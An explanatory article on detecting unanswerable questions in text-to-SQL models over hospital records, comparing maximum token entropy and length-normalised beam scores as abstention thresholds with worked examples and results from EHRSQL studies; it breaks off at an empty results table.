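# Using generation entropy and beam-search scores to detect unanswerable inputs in sequence-to-sequence models

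## Unanswerable inputs and the two confidence signals

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one string of text into another, such as a German sentence into an English one, an article into a summary, or a question into a database query. It returns an output for every input, even a question like "When is the next earliest hospital visit of patient 73652?" when the database holds only past records.

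Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *EHRSQL*, built this question from a poll of hospital staff and linked it to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL* that the MIMIC-III tables do not record doctors' appointments. Lee and colleagues also deleted every record after the date they set as "now". Because no query can return the right answer, the question is an unanswerable input, meaning one with no correct output.

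A model can still write a query that runs. Here is a made-up but plausible one, in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

`select admittime from admissions where subject_id = 73652 order by admittime desc limit 1`

It returns the date of the patient's most recent admission. The nurse asked for a date, so nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong. Lee and colleagues report a similar real case, with an unanswerable question about how long it took to get a venous catheter for patient 31854. Their model wrote a query that subtracts an admission date from a discharge date, and the database returned 8.6 days, the length of a hospital stay. For another unanswerable question, about the duration of a transfusion, the generated query crashed. The crash is less harmful because users won't mistake an error message for a medical fact.

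A safer system would abstain by returning a refusal instead of the generated output. To do this, it needs a signal that the output is unreliable, and generation provides two candidates with little extra computation. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text. The beam score measures how probable the selected output is under the model. The designer sets a threshold for one of these signals, and the system abstains when the entropy is too high or the beam score is too low. This doesn't require training the model on unanswerable questions, though examples of them help in choosing the threshold.

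### How the model writes a query

Turning questions into SQL goes by the name of text-to-SQL. Lee and colleagues used T5-base, a general-purpose model from Google with two parts: an encoder, which converts the question into numerical vectors, and a decoder, which writes the query one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the decoder assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the question and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole output is the product of these conditional probabilities. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, write it as

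$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

where x is the input, y the output and L the number of tokens in the output.

Every training question in the hospital data has a correct query, and training raises the probability of that query. Because the training data contains no examples of refusals, the model learns no output that means "the database does not hold this". Its output for the appointment question is an extrapolation from questions that had answers.

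There remains the problem of choosing an output. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V| to the power L different outputs of length L, far too many to compare. The simplest shortcut, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every position and never looks back. Beam search is a little more careful. It works with a fixed number k of partial outputs, the beams, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the empty output and keep the k most probable first tokens.
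2. Extend each of the k partial outputs by every token in the vocabulary, and multiply its probability by that of the new token.
3. Of all these extensions keep the k most probable and drop the rest.
4. Set an output aside as finished when it reaches the end-of-output token. When the search stops, return the finished output with the best score.

Suppose the beam width k is 2 and the next token in the query must be a column name. The model gives `admittime` a probability of 0.5, `dischtime` 0.4 and `dob` 0.1. Beam search keeps the first two. The best next token has probability 0.5 after `admittime` and 0.9 after `dischtime`. The products are 0.25 and 0.36, so the path through `dischtime` now ranks first, although greedy decoding would have discarded it one step earlier.

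Programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because the product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes too small to store accurately. Lee and colleagues ran the search with five beams, as did Yang and colleagues. The search can miss the most probable output, because it discards a query whose opening ranks sixth at any step, even if the complete query would have been the most probable.

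### Abstaining as prediction with a reject option

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer predates neural text generation by decades. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for pattern recognition and related the error rate to the rejection rate. The rule accepts the most probable class if its probability given the observation reaches a threshold, and rejects the observation otherwise. The best threshold depends on how harmful an error is relative to a rejection.

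Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true probabilities, but a neural network only estimates them, and its estimates can be poor. The appointment question poses a further problem because every candidate query is wrong, and the probabilities only rank these wrong queries against each other.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the vocabulary that most later work uses. Their selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The function f makes the prediction, and the selection function g decides whether to release it: g(x) = 1 means answer, g(x) = 0 means abstain. (They also allow values in between, for a system that abstains at random with some probability.) Two numbers then describe the system:

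$$\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(X), Y)\, g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}$$

E is the average over the inputs the system receives, Y is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss, which here is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is then the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers every input has full coverage and the same risk as the underlying model, while one that refuses every input makes no errors but is useless. With a good confidence signal, each reduction in coverage removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so risk falls.

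El-Yaniv and Wiener show that thresholding a confidence score is not always the best way to build g. They study a noise-free setting, in which some classifier in the set under consideration labels every input correctly, and they require a system that never errs. The optimal strategy is to abstain on an input whenever two classifiers that both fit the training data disagree about it. This strategy has the largest coverage of any error-free strategy, and they note that the common heuristic of thresholding soft classification values does not produce it. With a finite set of candidate classifiers, the guaranteed coverage approaches 1 as the training set grows. With linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, an unfavourable distribution of inputs can force the system to reject everything. These guarantees do not carry over to the hospital question, because the theory assumes that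 each input has a correct label. The disagreement criterion is still relevant, because a single model's probabilities contain no information about what other equally well-fitting models would predict.

The literature on the reject option also separates two reasons for declining, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that ambiguity rejection applies where the correct label is itself ambiguous, and novelty rejection where there was little or no training data. The appointment question looks like a case of novelty, since training contained nothing like it. Token entropy and the beam score are closer to measures of ambiguity, because they depend on how the model divides its probability among outputs. Using them to catch unanswerable questions assumes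 that unfamiliar inputs will also make the model divide its probability.

For text-to-SQL, Lee and colleagues evaluate a system by running its queries and comparing the returned answers with the correct ones. Execution precision is the number of correctly answered questions divided by the number of questions answered. Execution recall divides the same number by the number of answerable questions, including those the system refused.

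In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 67 are answerable and 33 are not. A system answers 70. Sixty answers are right, 4 are wrong queries for answerable questions, and 6 are queries for unanswerable ones. Coverage is 70 percent and risk is 10/70, or about 14 percent. Execution precision is 60/70, about 86 percent, which is 1 minus the risk. Execution recall is 60/67, about 90 percent. If the same system never refused, its precision could not exceed 67 percent even with a correct query for every answerable question, because the other 33 answers would all count as errors. Lee and colleagues combine the two measures in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is about 88 percent here.

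Papers do not all use these terms the same way. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) cites El-Yaniv and Wiener but uses "coverage" for the share of wrong queries that the system catches. Under this definition, a system that answers almost nothing can still have high coverage.

### Entropy and beam score as formulas

Write p_i(v) for the probability that the model assigns to token v at position i, given the input and the tokens before that position. The token entropy at position i is

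$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} p_i(v) \ln p_i(v)$$

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. Two equally probable tokens give ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and three give about 1.10. The maximum is ln |V|, or about 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

An output of L tokens has L entropies, and a system that needs one number has to reduce them somehow. Two common choices are the maximum and the mean:

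$$H_{\max} = \max_i H_i, \qquad H_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i$$

Yang and colleagues use the maximum, so only the most uncertain token counts. Somov and Tutubalina do the same, reasoning that a sequence is only as good as its weakest token prediction. This suits SQL rather well, since one wrong column name spoils an otherwise correct query. However, uncertainty over a single harmless choice between tokens is enough to trigger a refusal, and a long output has more positions where this can happen.

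The other signal starts from the probabilities of the tokens that beam search actually selected. Their logarithms add up to the total log-probability of the output, and dividing by the length gives the beam score as Yang and colleagues define it:

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p_i(y_i), \qquad s(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

Both numbers are at most zero and usually negative. Each additional token can only lower the total, so without the division, short outputs would be favoured over long ones. Low entropy and a high beam score both indicate confidence, so a system abstains when the entropy is above one threshold or the beam score is below another.

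The two formulas look alike because both use token log-probabilities. The entropy H_i averages −ln p_i(v) over all tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities, while the beam score uses only the logarithm for the selected token. Suppose that at some position the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The entropy is 0.33 nats whichever token is selected, but the log-probability is −0.11 for the first and −2.30 for the second. Beam search sometimes selects the less probable token because the tokens that follow it give the whole sequence a better score. Malinin and Gales relate entropy to the chance of an error at this position, and the log-probability to the chance that this particular token is an error.

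Malinin and Gales also measured what difference this makes. With an ensemble of ten translation models, they sorted the translations by uncertainty, replaced the most uncertain ones step by step with reference translations, and compared the gain in quality with that of a perfect ordering. The resulting prediction rejection ratio is 100 for a perfect ordering and 0 for an uninformative one. For English to German, the length-normalised log-probability reached 45.8 and the mean token entropy 28.1. For English to French, the figures were 39.0 and 25.9. In speech recognition on clean recordings, the gap was much smaller, 65.9 against 61.2. Malinin and Gales explain the pattern by noting that many tokens can be acceptable at a given position in a translation, so the probabilities of the tokens not generated add mostly irrelevant information. These results are good evidence for preferring the beam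 score for finding bad translations of ordinary sentences. They do not settle the matter for unanswerable inputs, where the probabilities of all the tokens at a position may be informative, and they do not cover the maximum entropy.

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) represents all possible outputs as a tree in which each branch adds a token. An output's probability belongs to one path through the tree, while the entropy at a position takes in all the tokens that could have come next. But the entropies along the selected path still leave out most of the tree. If two openings each have a probability of 0.49, every entropy after the fork describes only the branch that the search took.

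The two signals also require different outputs from the model. The beam score needs only the log-probability of each selected token, which some commercial models provide through their programming interface. Entropy needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. Herbold and Lemmerich report that one tokenizer used by OpenAI has 199,997 tokens, so a 20-token query involves about four million probabilities instead of 20. Somov and Tutubalina computed the maximum entropy for the models they had fine-tuned, but for a system built on a GPT model they used the mean log-probability because they could not access the full distribution.

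A partial remedy is to compute the entropy from only the few most probable tokens, which works better the more probability those tokens hold. If the top five hold 99 percent, the remaining 199,992 tokens can contribute at most about 0.17 nats, but the missing part could exceed 6 nats if the top five hold only half. The approximation is therefore weakest for the flat distributions that a refusal rule ought to catch, although a designer can treat a low top-five share as a warning itself.

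An unanswerable question may flatten the model's probability distribution where it has to choose a table, column or value. The grammar of SQL fixes most tokens in a query, so at most positions the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. For a familiar question, the wording points to one column. For the appointment question, no column fits, but several fit partly, such as the admission date, the discharge date and perhaps the time of a measurement. Each resembles something the model learned from a question with similar words. If the probability splits among these columns, the entropy at that position rises and the selected token gets a low probability, which also lowers the beam score.

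That condition may not hold, because training constrains the probabilities only on answerable questions. On all other inputs, their shape depends on chance and on resemblance to the training questions, so a single near miss may get most of the probability. Many training questions about hospital time ask for the length of a stay, which might explain the catheter query if "how long" led the model to a familiar template. Such a confident error, a wrong output that scores as certain, passes any threshold loose enough to accept ordinary answers. How often this happens varies with the model and the task and has to be measured.

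### One example, two opposite rankings

A single uncertain decoding step affects the two signals so differently that they can rank the same two outputs in opposite order. Consider two outputs of 20 tokens each.

In output A, 19 tokens each have probability 0.99, with a single alternative at 0.01. At the remaining position, three candidates have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the model outputs the first. Output A could be a query that is routine except for one column name. In output B, every token has probability 0.94, with a single alternative at 0.06, so the uncertainty is mild throughout.

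The total log-probability of A is 19 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.40 = −0.191 − 0.916 = −1.107. Dividing by 20 gives a beam score of −0.055. For B, the total is 20 × ln 0.94 = −1.238, and the beam score is −0.062. The entropy is 0.056 nats for a 0.99/0.01 split, 1.081 for the three-way choice, and 0.227 for a 0.94/0.06 split.

| Signal | Output A | Output B | Less certain output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −1.107 | −1.238 | B |
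| Beam score | −0.055 | −0.062 | B |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.107 | 0.227 | B |
| Maximum entropy (nats) | 1.081 | 0.227 | A |

A system that abstains below a beam score of −0.06 would accept A and reject B, while one that abstains above a maximum entropy of 0.5 nats would do the reverse. Mean entropy ranks A and B in the same order as the beam score, so the disagreement here comes much more from the choice between averaging and taking the maximum than from the choice between entropy and log-probability. Readers can easily miss this when a paper reports only that "entropy" did better or worse.

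Neither ranking is wrong. The model assigns output A as a whole a probability of 33 percent and output B 29 percent, so A is slightly more probable. But A contains one token with a probability of only 0.40, which means the alternatives together are more likely than the token chosen. If that token names the column, the alternatives would produce different answers and a refusal seems right. If the three candidates are interchangeable, such as three names for the same temporary table, the low probability is no reason to refuse. The same applies to the 20 slightly uncertain tokens in B. All these readings treat 0.40 as a 40 percent chance, which requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

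The contrast grows with output length. If output A had 80 more tokens at probability 0.99, as a longer query with plenty of routine syntax would, its beam score would rise from −0.055 to −0.019, because the one doubtful token would count for a hundredth of the average instead of a twentieth. The query would look much safer by this score, although the column name would be just as doubtful. The total log-probability would fall from −1.107 to −1.911, and the maximum entropy would stay at 1.081 nats. SQL queries over hospital records can be very long, with several nested levels, so this dilution is a practical concern.

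### Three events behind the same number

When the signal crosses the threshold, the input may be unanswerable. It may instead be answerable, but the model lacks the knowledge or skill to answer it and is about to get it wrong. Or the input may have several good outputs, with the probability spread across them. An entropy of 1.08 nats does not distinguish between these cases.

According to the *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024), a reliable system should abstain both when an input is unanswerable and when its answer is likely to be wrong. Confusing the two therefore does little harm when the system decides whether to answer, but the difference matters afterwards. More training data can fix a wrong query for an answerable question, but it cannot make a question about appointments answerable if the database does not record them. A nurse would want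 to know which of these problems caused the refusal.

Inputs with several good outputs are the more awkward case, because refusing them throws away a correct answer. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, measured how much human reference outputs for the same input differ, and compared translation, where they differ a lot, with grammar correction, where they differ less. They found that models spread their probability too widely on tasks and sentences with many acceptable outputs. In SQL, the same question often has one correct query that joins two tables and another that nests one query inside the other. Lee and colleagues asked their annotators to avoid joins and to nest wherever possible, mainly because nested queries could run faster on very large tables. A model trained on their data presumably has fewer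 equivalent queries to spread its probability over than one trained on queries that many people wrote in their own styles.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested directly how much mixing the causes hurts. They distinguish three sources of uncertainty, which match the three events fairly well: gaps in the model's knowledge, variability of the output, and ambiguity of the input. From existing questions they built 539 triplets. In each triplet, one question has a single correct answer. The second accepts any of several, for instance "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third had necessary information removed, so no one can answer it without asking for clarification. People checked the questions of all three types. The team then ran 16 uncertainty measures on five language models and scored the measures with the prediction rejection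 ratio, here scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random.

Three of the measures relate to the signals discussed here: sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy. Sequence probability corresponds to the total log-probability. Perplexity is a transformation of the mean log-probability and ranks outputs exactly as the length-normalised beam score would.

| Questions in the test | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy |
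|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.593 |
| Several correct answers | 0.417 | 0.372 | 0.405 |
| One correct answer, mixed with underspecified | 0.438 | 0.415 | 0.445 |
| All three types | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.401 |

All three measures lose between a quarter and a third of their value when knowledge gaps are no longer the only source of uncertainty. The other 13 measures, some much more elaborate, fell as well. In the results of Goloburda and colleagues, entropy and log-probability perform similarly on this kind of test. Mean entropy is slightly ahead on the questions with one answer, and sequence probability is slightly ahead when all the sources of uncertainty are combined. Confusion between sources may not explain the whole drop, since the rows contain different questions and the models' accuracy on them differs too. The underspecified questions are also unanswerable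 for a different reason than the appointment question. They lack details that a follow-up question can supply, whereas the information about the appointment is missing from the database, so clarifying the question doesn't help.

Ambiguous questions cause a related problem. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers. A model that has learned both will divide its probability between them, and a rule that treats this spread as a sign that the model lacks the answer will predict an error, even though either answer would count as correct. They found that, across six uncertainty measures, error prediction was better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers. Adding information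 about which questions were ambiguous improved error prediction, for some single measures by more than 10 points of prediction rejection ratio (on a scale of 100).

In the same study, the confidence scores barely revealed whether a question was ambiguous. On a dataset of ambiguous questions, with Llama-3.1-8B, each of the six measures separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55. The AUROC is the probability that the measure ranks a random ambiguous question above a random unambiguous one, so 0.50 is guessing. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. The model therefore contains some information about the source of the uncertainty, but most of it is lost when Staliūnaitė and colleagues reduce the output to one score.

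*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that a model's answers can be misleading evidence about whether a question is ambiguous. A model that has only seen the word "anagram" in this context will answer "anagram" every time, so its entropy is low even though the question is ambiguous. Conversely, a model that doesn't know the relevant words may give many different answers to a clear question. The paper therefore proposes estimating ambiguity from the question's plausible interpretations, before the model generates any answer.

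Another approach compares the predictions of several models. Malinin and Gales divide total uncertainty into data uncertainty, which belongs to the task itself, and knowledge uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of understanding of the data. They estimate knowledge uncertainty by training several copies of a model from different random starting points, then subtracting the average of the individual entropies from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The difference measures how much the models' predictions differ. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a similar criterion, abstaining where equally good classifiers differ. Goloburda and colleagues note that the division does not fit language perfectly. For example, ambiguity in a question should count as irreducible data uncertainty, but a clarifying question can remove it.

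If two models both give the tokens `admittime` and `dischtime` a probability of 0.5 each, their averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does each model's own prediction. Subtracting the average of the individual entropies from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives zero, because both models rate the two tokens as equally likely. If one model instead gives `admittime` 0.99 and the other gives `dischtime` 0.99, the average is still 0.5 for each token, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but the individual entropies are only 0.056, so the difference is 0.64. A hospital that runs only one of these two models gets an entropy of 0.056 nats and a log-probability of −0.01 at that position, so its system sends the query to the database.

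## Setting an entropy threshold on hospital database questions

The number of wrong queries that get past a threshold depends on what people ask, so Lee and colleagues began by collecting real questions. In February 2021 they polled staff at Konyang University Hospital in South Korea, asking what they often look for in the hospital's structured records, as if they were talking to a voice assistant. The 222 valid respondents, who included physicians, nurses, insurance reviewers and health-records staff, supplied 1,742 utterances without having seen the table or column names. The instructions gave examples of questions to avoid, such as those that need outside medical knowledge or ask for the reasons behind a clinical decision, but some respondents asked them anyway.

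The team merged duplicates and turned the rest into templates with slots for drug names, patient numbers and dates. This left 174 answerable templates and 56 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable templates came from utterances the team had filtered out, on topics such as side effects, the next check-up, or whether a patient had signed a consent form. One example in the published data is "tell me what medicine to use to relieve a headache in hypertensive patients."

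Four graduate students spent five months writing SQL for the answerable templates on two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, which holds records from critical care units across the United States in 2014 and 2015. The team then filled the slots with database values and varied the wording with paraphrases written by people and language models, producing 24,411 questions. Their queries nest 2.7 levels deep on average, and 93 percent use a time column. Many text-to-SQL systems of the period could only write queries within the grammar of Spider, a general benchmark, which covered 107 of the 1,515 answerable validation questions. Lee and colleagues therefore chose T5, which can write any string.

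Each database has about 9,300 training questions, 1,100 validation questions for choosing settings such as the threshold, and 1,800 test questions for the final measurement. Unanswerable questions appear only in the validation and test sets, where they make up 33 percent. Lee and colleagues chose this share when they built the sets, so it does not estimate how often hospital staff ask such questions.

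This test is fairly easy for an entropy threshold. Every answerable template also occurs in training, so only the paraphrase and the slot values are new, and most drug and procedure names are spelled exactly as in the database. The model should therefore be confident on answerable questions. The unanswerable questions share recurring phrases, which may make them easier to detect than unanswerable questions with more varied wording.

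### Two rules for choosing the threshold

Lee and colleagues used maximum entropy as the signal, adapting the idea from earlier work on uncertainty, including that of Malinin and Gales. They compared two ways of setting the threshold, both of which begin by running the trained model on every validation question and recording the maximum entropy of each query.

The clustering rule splits these entropies into two groups with K-means, a standard algorithm:

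1. Choose two starting values as the centres of the groups.
2. Assign every entropy to the nearer centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the entropies assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no entropy changes groups.
5. Set the threshold at the boundary, halfway between the two centres.

The first rule assumes that the high-entropy group consists of unanswerable questions. The percentile rule is simpler. It sets the threshold at the 67th percentile of the entropies because 33 percent of the validation questions are unanswerable. Neither rule uses the labels of individual questions, but the percentile rule requires knowing what share of them is unanswerable.

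A made-up set of nine questions shows how the two rules can give different results. Six are answerable, with maximum entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 nats. Three are unanswerable, with maximum entropies of 0.30, 1.20 and 1.50 nats. K-means puts the two largest values in one group, with a centre of 1.35, and the other seven in another, with a centre of 0.08. The boundary is 0.71, so the unanswerable question at 0.30 gets an answer. This happens because k-means groups similar values, and a few very high entropies can raise the boundary. The percentile rule refuses the top third, so its threshold falls between 0.10 and 0.30 and it refuses all three unanswerable questions.

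The evaluation example in the code that Lee and colleagues published for MIMIC-III uses an entropy threshold of 0.14923561. If the threshold is in nats, it is strict. With two candidate tokens, the entropy reaches 0.149 when the less likely one has a probability of only about 3.4 percent, and a single such position is enough for a refusal. Outputs A and B from the earlier comparison, with maximum entropies of 1.081 and 0.227 nats, would both exceed the threshold.

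### What the thresholds did on the test set

For T5 on the MIMIC-III test questions, Lee and colleagues report these results, in percent:

| Threshold | Execution precision | Execution recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 95.4 | 76.6 |
| Clustering | 75.0 | 94.8 | 83.8 |
| Percentile | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 |

The eICU results are close to these, with F1 scores of 76.5, 82.5 and 89.5. Adding the names of all tables and columns to the model's input made little difference. The test questions became public in April 2024. Lee and colleagues corrected some of the SQL and wording in March 2026, so a rerun on the current version may give slightly different figures.

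The first row shows that the model itself was good at writing SQL. It answered 95.4 percent of the answerable questions correctly, and its precision was low almost entirely because it also answered the 33 percent that had no answer. Lee and colleagues also report how well each rule separates answerable from unanswerable questions, whether or not the query is right. Combining the two sets of scores gives approximate counts for every 1,000 test questions, of which 670 are answerable and 330 are not:

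| Per 1,000 questions | No threshold | Clustering | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 639 | 635 | 610 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 31 | 21 | 10 |
| Answers to unanswerable questions | 330 | 191 | 67 |
| Refusals | 0 | 153 | 313 |

Clustering loses only 4 right answers, but it lets through 191 of the 330 unanswerable questions. The percentile rule loses 25 more right answers than clustering and blocks 135 more wrong ones. It refuses 50 answerable questions, 21 of which would have received a wrong answer. Although Lee and colleagues designed the threshold for unanswerable questions, it also catches about two thirds of the model's SQL mistakes on answerable questions.

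Lee and colleagues say the percentile rule's better performance is expected because the validation and test sets have the same proportion of unanswerable questions. The rule starts with the correct number of refusals and only has to rank the questions correctly. The clustering rule has to infer that number from the distribution of entropies, and it refuses less than half as many questions as it should. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of knowing the proportion than for the merits of percentiles.

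Even with the right share, the percentile rule's precision fell from 94.3 percent on the validation set to 88.8 percent on the test set. By the same arithmetic, unanswerable questions that got an answer rose from about 31 to 67 per 1,000, and answerable questions that were refused rose from about 38 to 50. The share of unanswerable questions was the same in both sets, so the entropies of the two groups must have overlapped more in the test set. A hospital that relied on the validation precision would expect about half as many unanswerable questions to get an answer as actually did.

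### Overlapping entropies

Lee and colleagues compared the maximum entropies of answerable and unanswerable questions with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The difference was significant at p < 0.001, but they report that no threshold separates the two groups cleanly.

These findings are compatible, because a significance test on this many questions detects even a weak tendency. With 1,100 questions, a third of them unanswerable, the test would reach p < 0.001 even if a random unanswerable question had higher entropy than a random answerable one only about 56 percent of the time, which would be nearly useless for deciding when to refuse. The actual separation is much better, as the test counts show. About 7 percent of the answerable questions lie above the percentile threshold, and 20 percent of the unanswerable ones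 lie below it. For the clustering threshold, the figures are 2 and 58 percent. Raising the threshold means refusing fewer answerable questions but accepting more unanswerable ones.

The paper's supplement lists the venous catheter question among the unanswerable questions that got past the threshold. The model's query for it returned the length of a hospital stay. The supplement also lists an answerable question about the length of patient 3745's last hospital stay. The two queries differ only in the patient number and the sort order, which selects the first stay for the catheter question and the last stay for the other. So the model reproduced a query pattern it had learned for another question. Since the query passed the threshold, the model must have been nearly certain of every token, including the ones that made the query wrong.

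The other example is the transfusion question, whose query crashed. The query was meant to subtract the time of the procedure from the discharge date, but it used a column from the admissions table without including that table. The crash was lucky, because MIMIC-III as used here has no real procedure times, and Lee and colleagues had filled the column with the discharge time. A correctly written query would have subtracted the discharge time from itself and returned zero days as the length of the transfusion.

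Conversely, the system refused a question about how many patients received magnesium sulfate in the same month after mechanical ventilation, although the generated query matched the reference. This query is long, with two subqueries joined on the patient and several date conditions, and at least one of its tokens had an entropy above the threshold. The refusal of "How is naproxen taken?" was more useful. The question is answerable with a one-line query, but the model wrote a query that searched the fluid intake records for "niroxen" and put the drug's name where a patient number belongs.

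### When the share of unanswerable questions changes

A hospital might see far fewer unanswerable questions than 33 in 100, for instance once its staff have learned what the database contains. The effect depends on whether the hospital keeps the threshold's percentile or its entropy value.

Suppose it keeps the percentile and recalculates the threshold on each month's questions, so that the system always refuses the third with the highest entropy. If only 5 in 100 questions are unanswerable, the 33 refusals can include at most those 5. At least 28 of the refused questions are answerable, and execution recall cannot exceed 67/95, or about 71 percent. This holds even if the entropies rank the questions perfectly. In general, if the system refuses a share r and a share u is unanswerable, then

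$$\text{answerable questions refused} \ge r - u, \qquad \text{unanswerable questions answered} \ge u - r$$

as shares of all questions. Only one of these bounds is above zero at a time. If half of the questions are unanswerable, the system has to answer at least 17 of them per 100, and its precision cannot exceed 50/67, or 75 percent.

Now suppose the hospital keeps the entropy value, as in the published code, which takes the threshold as a number. The share of refusals then moves with the questions. If the entropies within each group stay as they were in the MIMIC-III test set, the system refuses about 7 percent of the answerable questions and 80 percent of the unanswerable ones, whatever the mix:

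| Unanswerable per 100 | Always refusing 33 | Refusals with a fixed entropy value | Precision with a fixed entropy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | at least 28 answerable questions refused | 11 | 97% |
| 33 | no forced errors | 31 | 89% |
| 50 | at least 17 unanswerable questions answered | 44 | 81% |

The fixed value clearly works better, but precision still depends on the share of unanswerable questions, ranging from 81 to 97 percent. A precision measured on a test set with 33 percent unanswerable questions therefore does not apply to a hospital with a different mix. With 5 unanswerable questions per 100, about 7 of the 11 refusals are of answerable questions, and the model would have answered roughly 4 of those 7 correctly. A higher threshold might be better for such a hospital, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does.

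Assuming that entropies within each group stay the same is also optimistic. New staff, new kinds of questions or a retrained model could shift them, and a fixed threshold can then fail in ways the table does not show.

### The clustering rule in a later thesis

The percentile rule is awkward for anyone who wants to change the share of unanswerable questions. In *Towards Answering Unanswerable Questions*, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, Alexander (2025) tried to make some unanswerable questions answerable by adding tables on side effects, treatments and drug trade names to the database, and trained T5-base on 27,827 questions from MIMIC-III, eICU and a synthetic set about the new tables. Because the proportion of unanswerable questions now varied, Alexander considered clustering more suitable than a fixed percentile.

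K-means gave a threshold of 1.32, almost nine times the value Lee and colleagues used. This is the entropy of a choice among nearly four equally probable tokens. Alexander compared the K-means threshold with Lee and colleagues' value, rounded to 0.15, and with a threshold of 0.05 from a one-class support vector machine, which learns the normal range of one class of data and flags anything outside it. Accuracy below is the share of questions that each threshold classified correctly. "Resolved" questions are those that the new tables made answerable.

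| Questions | K-means, 1.32 | Lee and colleagues' value, 0.15 | One-class SVM, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Resolved | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unanswerable in the original data | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

Alexander concludes that K-means performs best. In the middle column, with a threshold of 0.15, Lee and colleagues' model refused about 7 percent of the answerable questions, while Alexander's refused 29 percent. Both models are T5-base but were trained on different data, so an entropy threshold has to be set again for each trained model.

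The K-means column supports a weaker conclusion than the one Alexander draws. A threshold as high as 1.32 accepts nearly everything, so it is bound to score well on the two groups that should get answers. Its accuracy on the original unanswerable questions is 0.21, meaning that the system answered 79 percent of them. Alexander regards this as expected because many of these questions had become answerable. But the thesis addresses only questions about diagnoses and medication. Alexander's own analysis of the wording found that "appointment", "number" and "address" were among the most prominent terms in the unanswerable questions, and the thesis sets such patient-specific questions aside. The added tables do not help answer a question about the next appointment, so the 79 percent probably include many wrong answers of the kind the threshold is meant to prevent.

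The clustering rule has the advantage of not needing the share of unanswerable questions as an input, but its threshold still depends on the data. K-means with two clusters always returns two groups, even if every question is answerable, and the boundary between them moves with the distribution of entropies.

Alexander also applied the threshold of 1.32 to a larger model, T5-large, which received medical synonyms along with each question. On 837 test questions that used unfamiliar names for drugs and diagnoses, the share of correct answers fell from 52.3 to 38.8 percent once the system could refuse to answer. Alexander calls the decline marginal, though it means about 113 correct answers were lost. The thesis's error analysis implies about 300 refusals in this group, so the other 190 or so withheld wrong queries.

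## Entropy against beam score when precision must reach 99 percent

Under the percentile threshold, about one answer in nine was still wrong. Yang and colleagues set a precision floor that requires at least 99 percent of the answers a system returns on the validation set to be right. Among the thresholds that meet this floor, they chose the one with the best recall and F1. The 99 percent figure follows the official EHRSQL leaderboard, and they defend it on the grounds that a doctor may act on a wrong answer, whereas a refusal only means that someone has to look the answer up.

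With this rule they compared maximum entropy and the beam score on the same model, T5-base with five beams, trained on 9,318 answerable MIMIC-III questions. The validation set has 760 answerable and 362 unanswerable questions. For the final measurement they used the EHRSQL test set, which was still hidden at the time, so they submitted queries and got back only scores. They also tried a word filter. It refuses any question that contains a phrase found mostly in unanswerable validation questions, such as "phone number", and leaves the rest to the signal. All figures are in percent:

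| System | Validation precision | Validation recall | Test precision | Test recall | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
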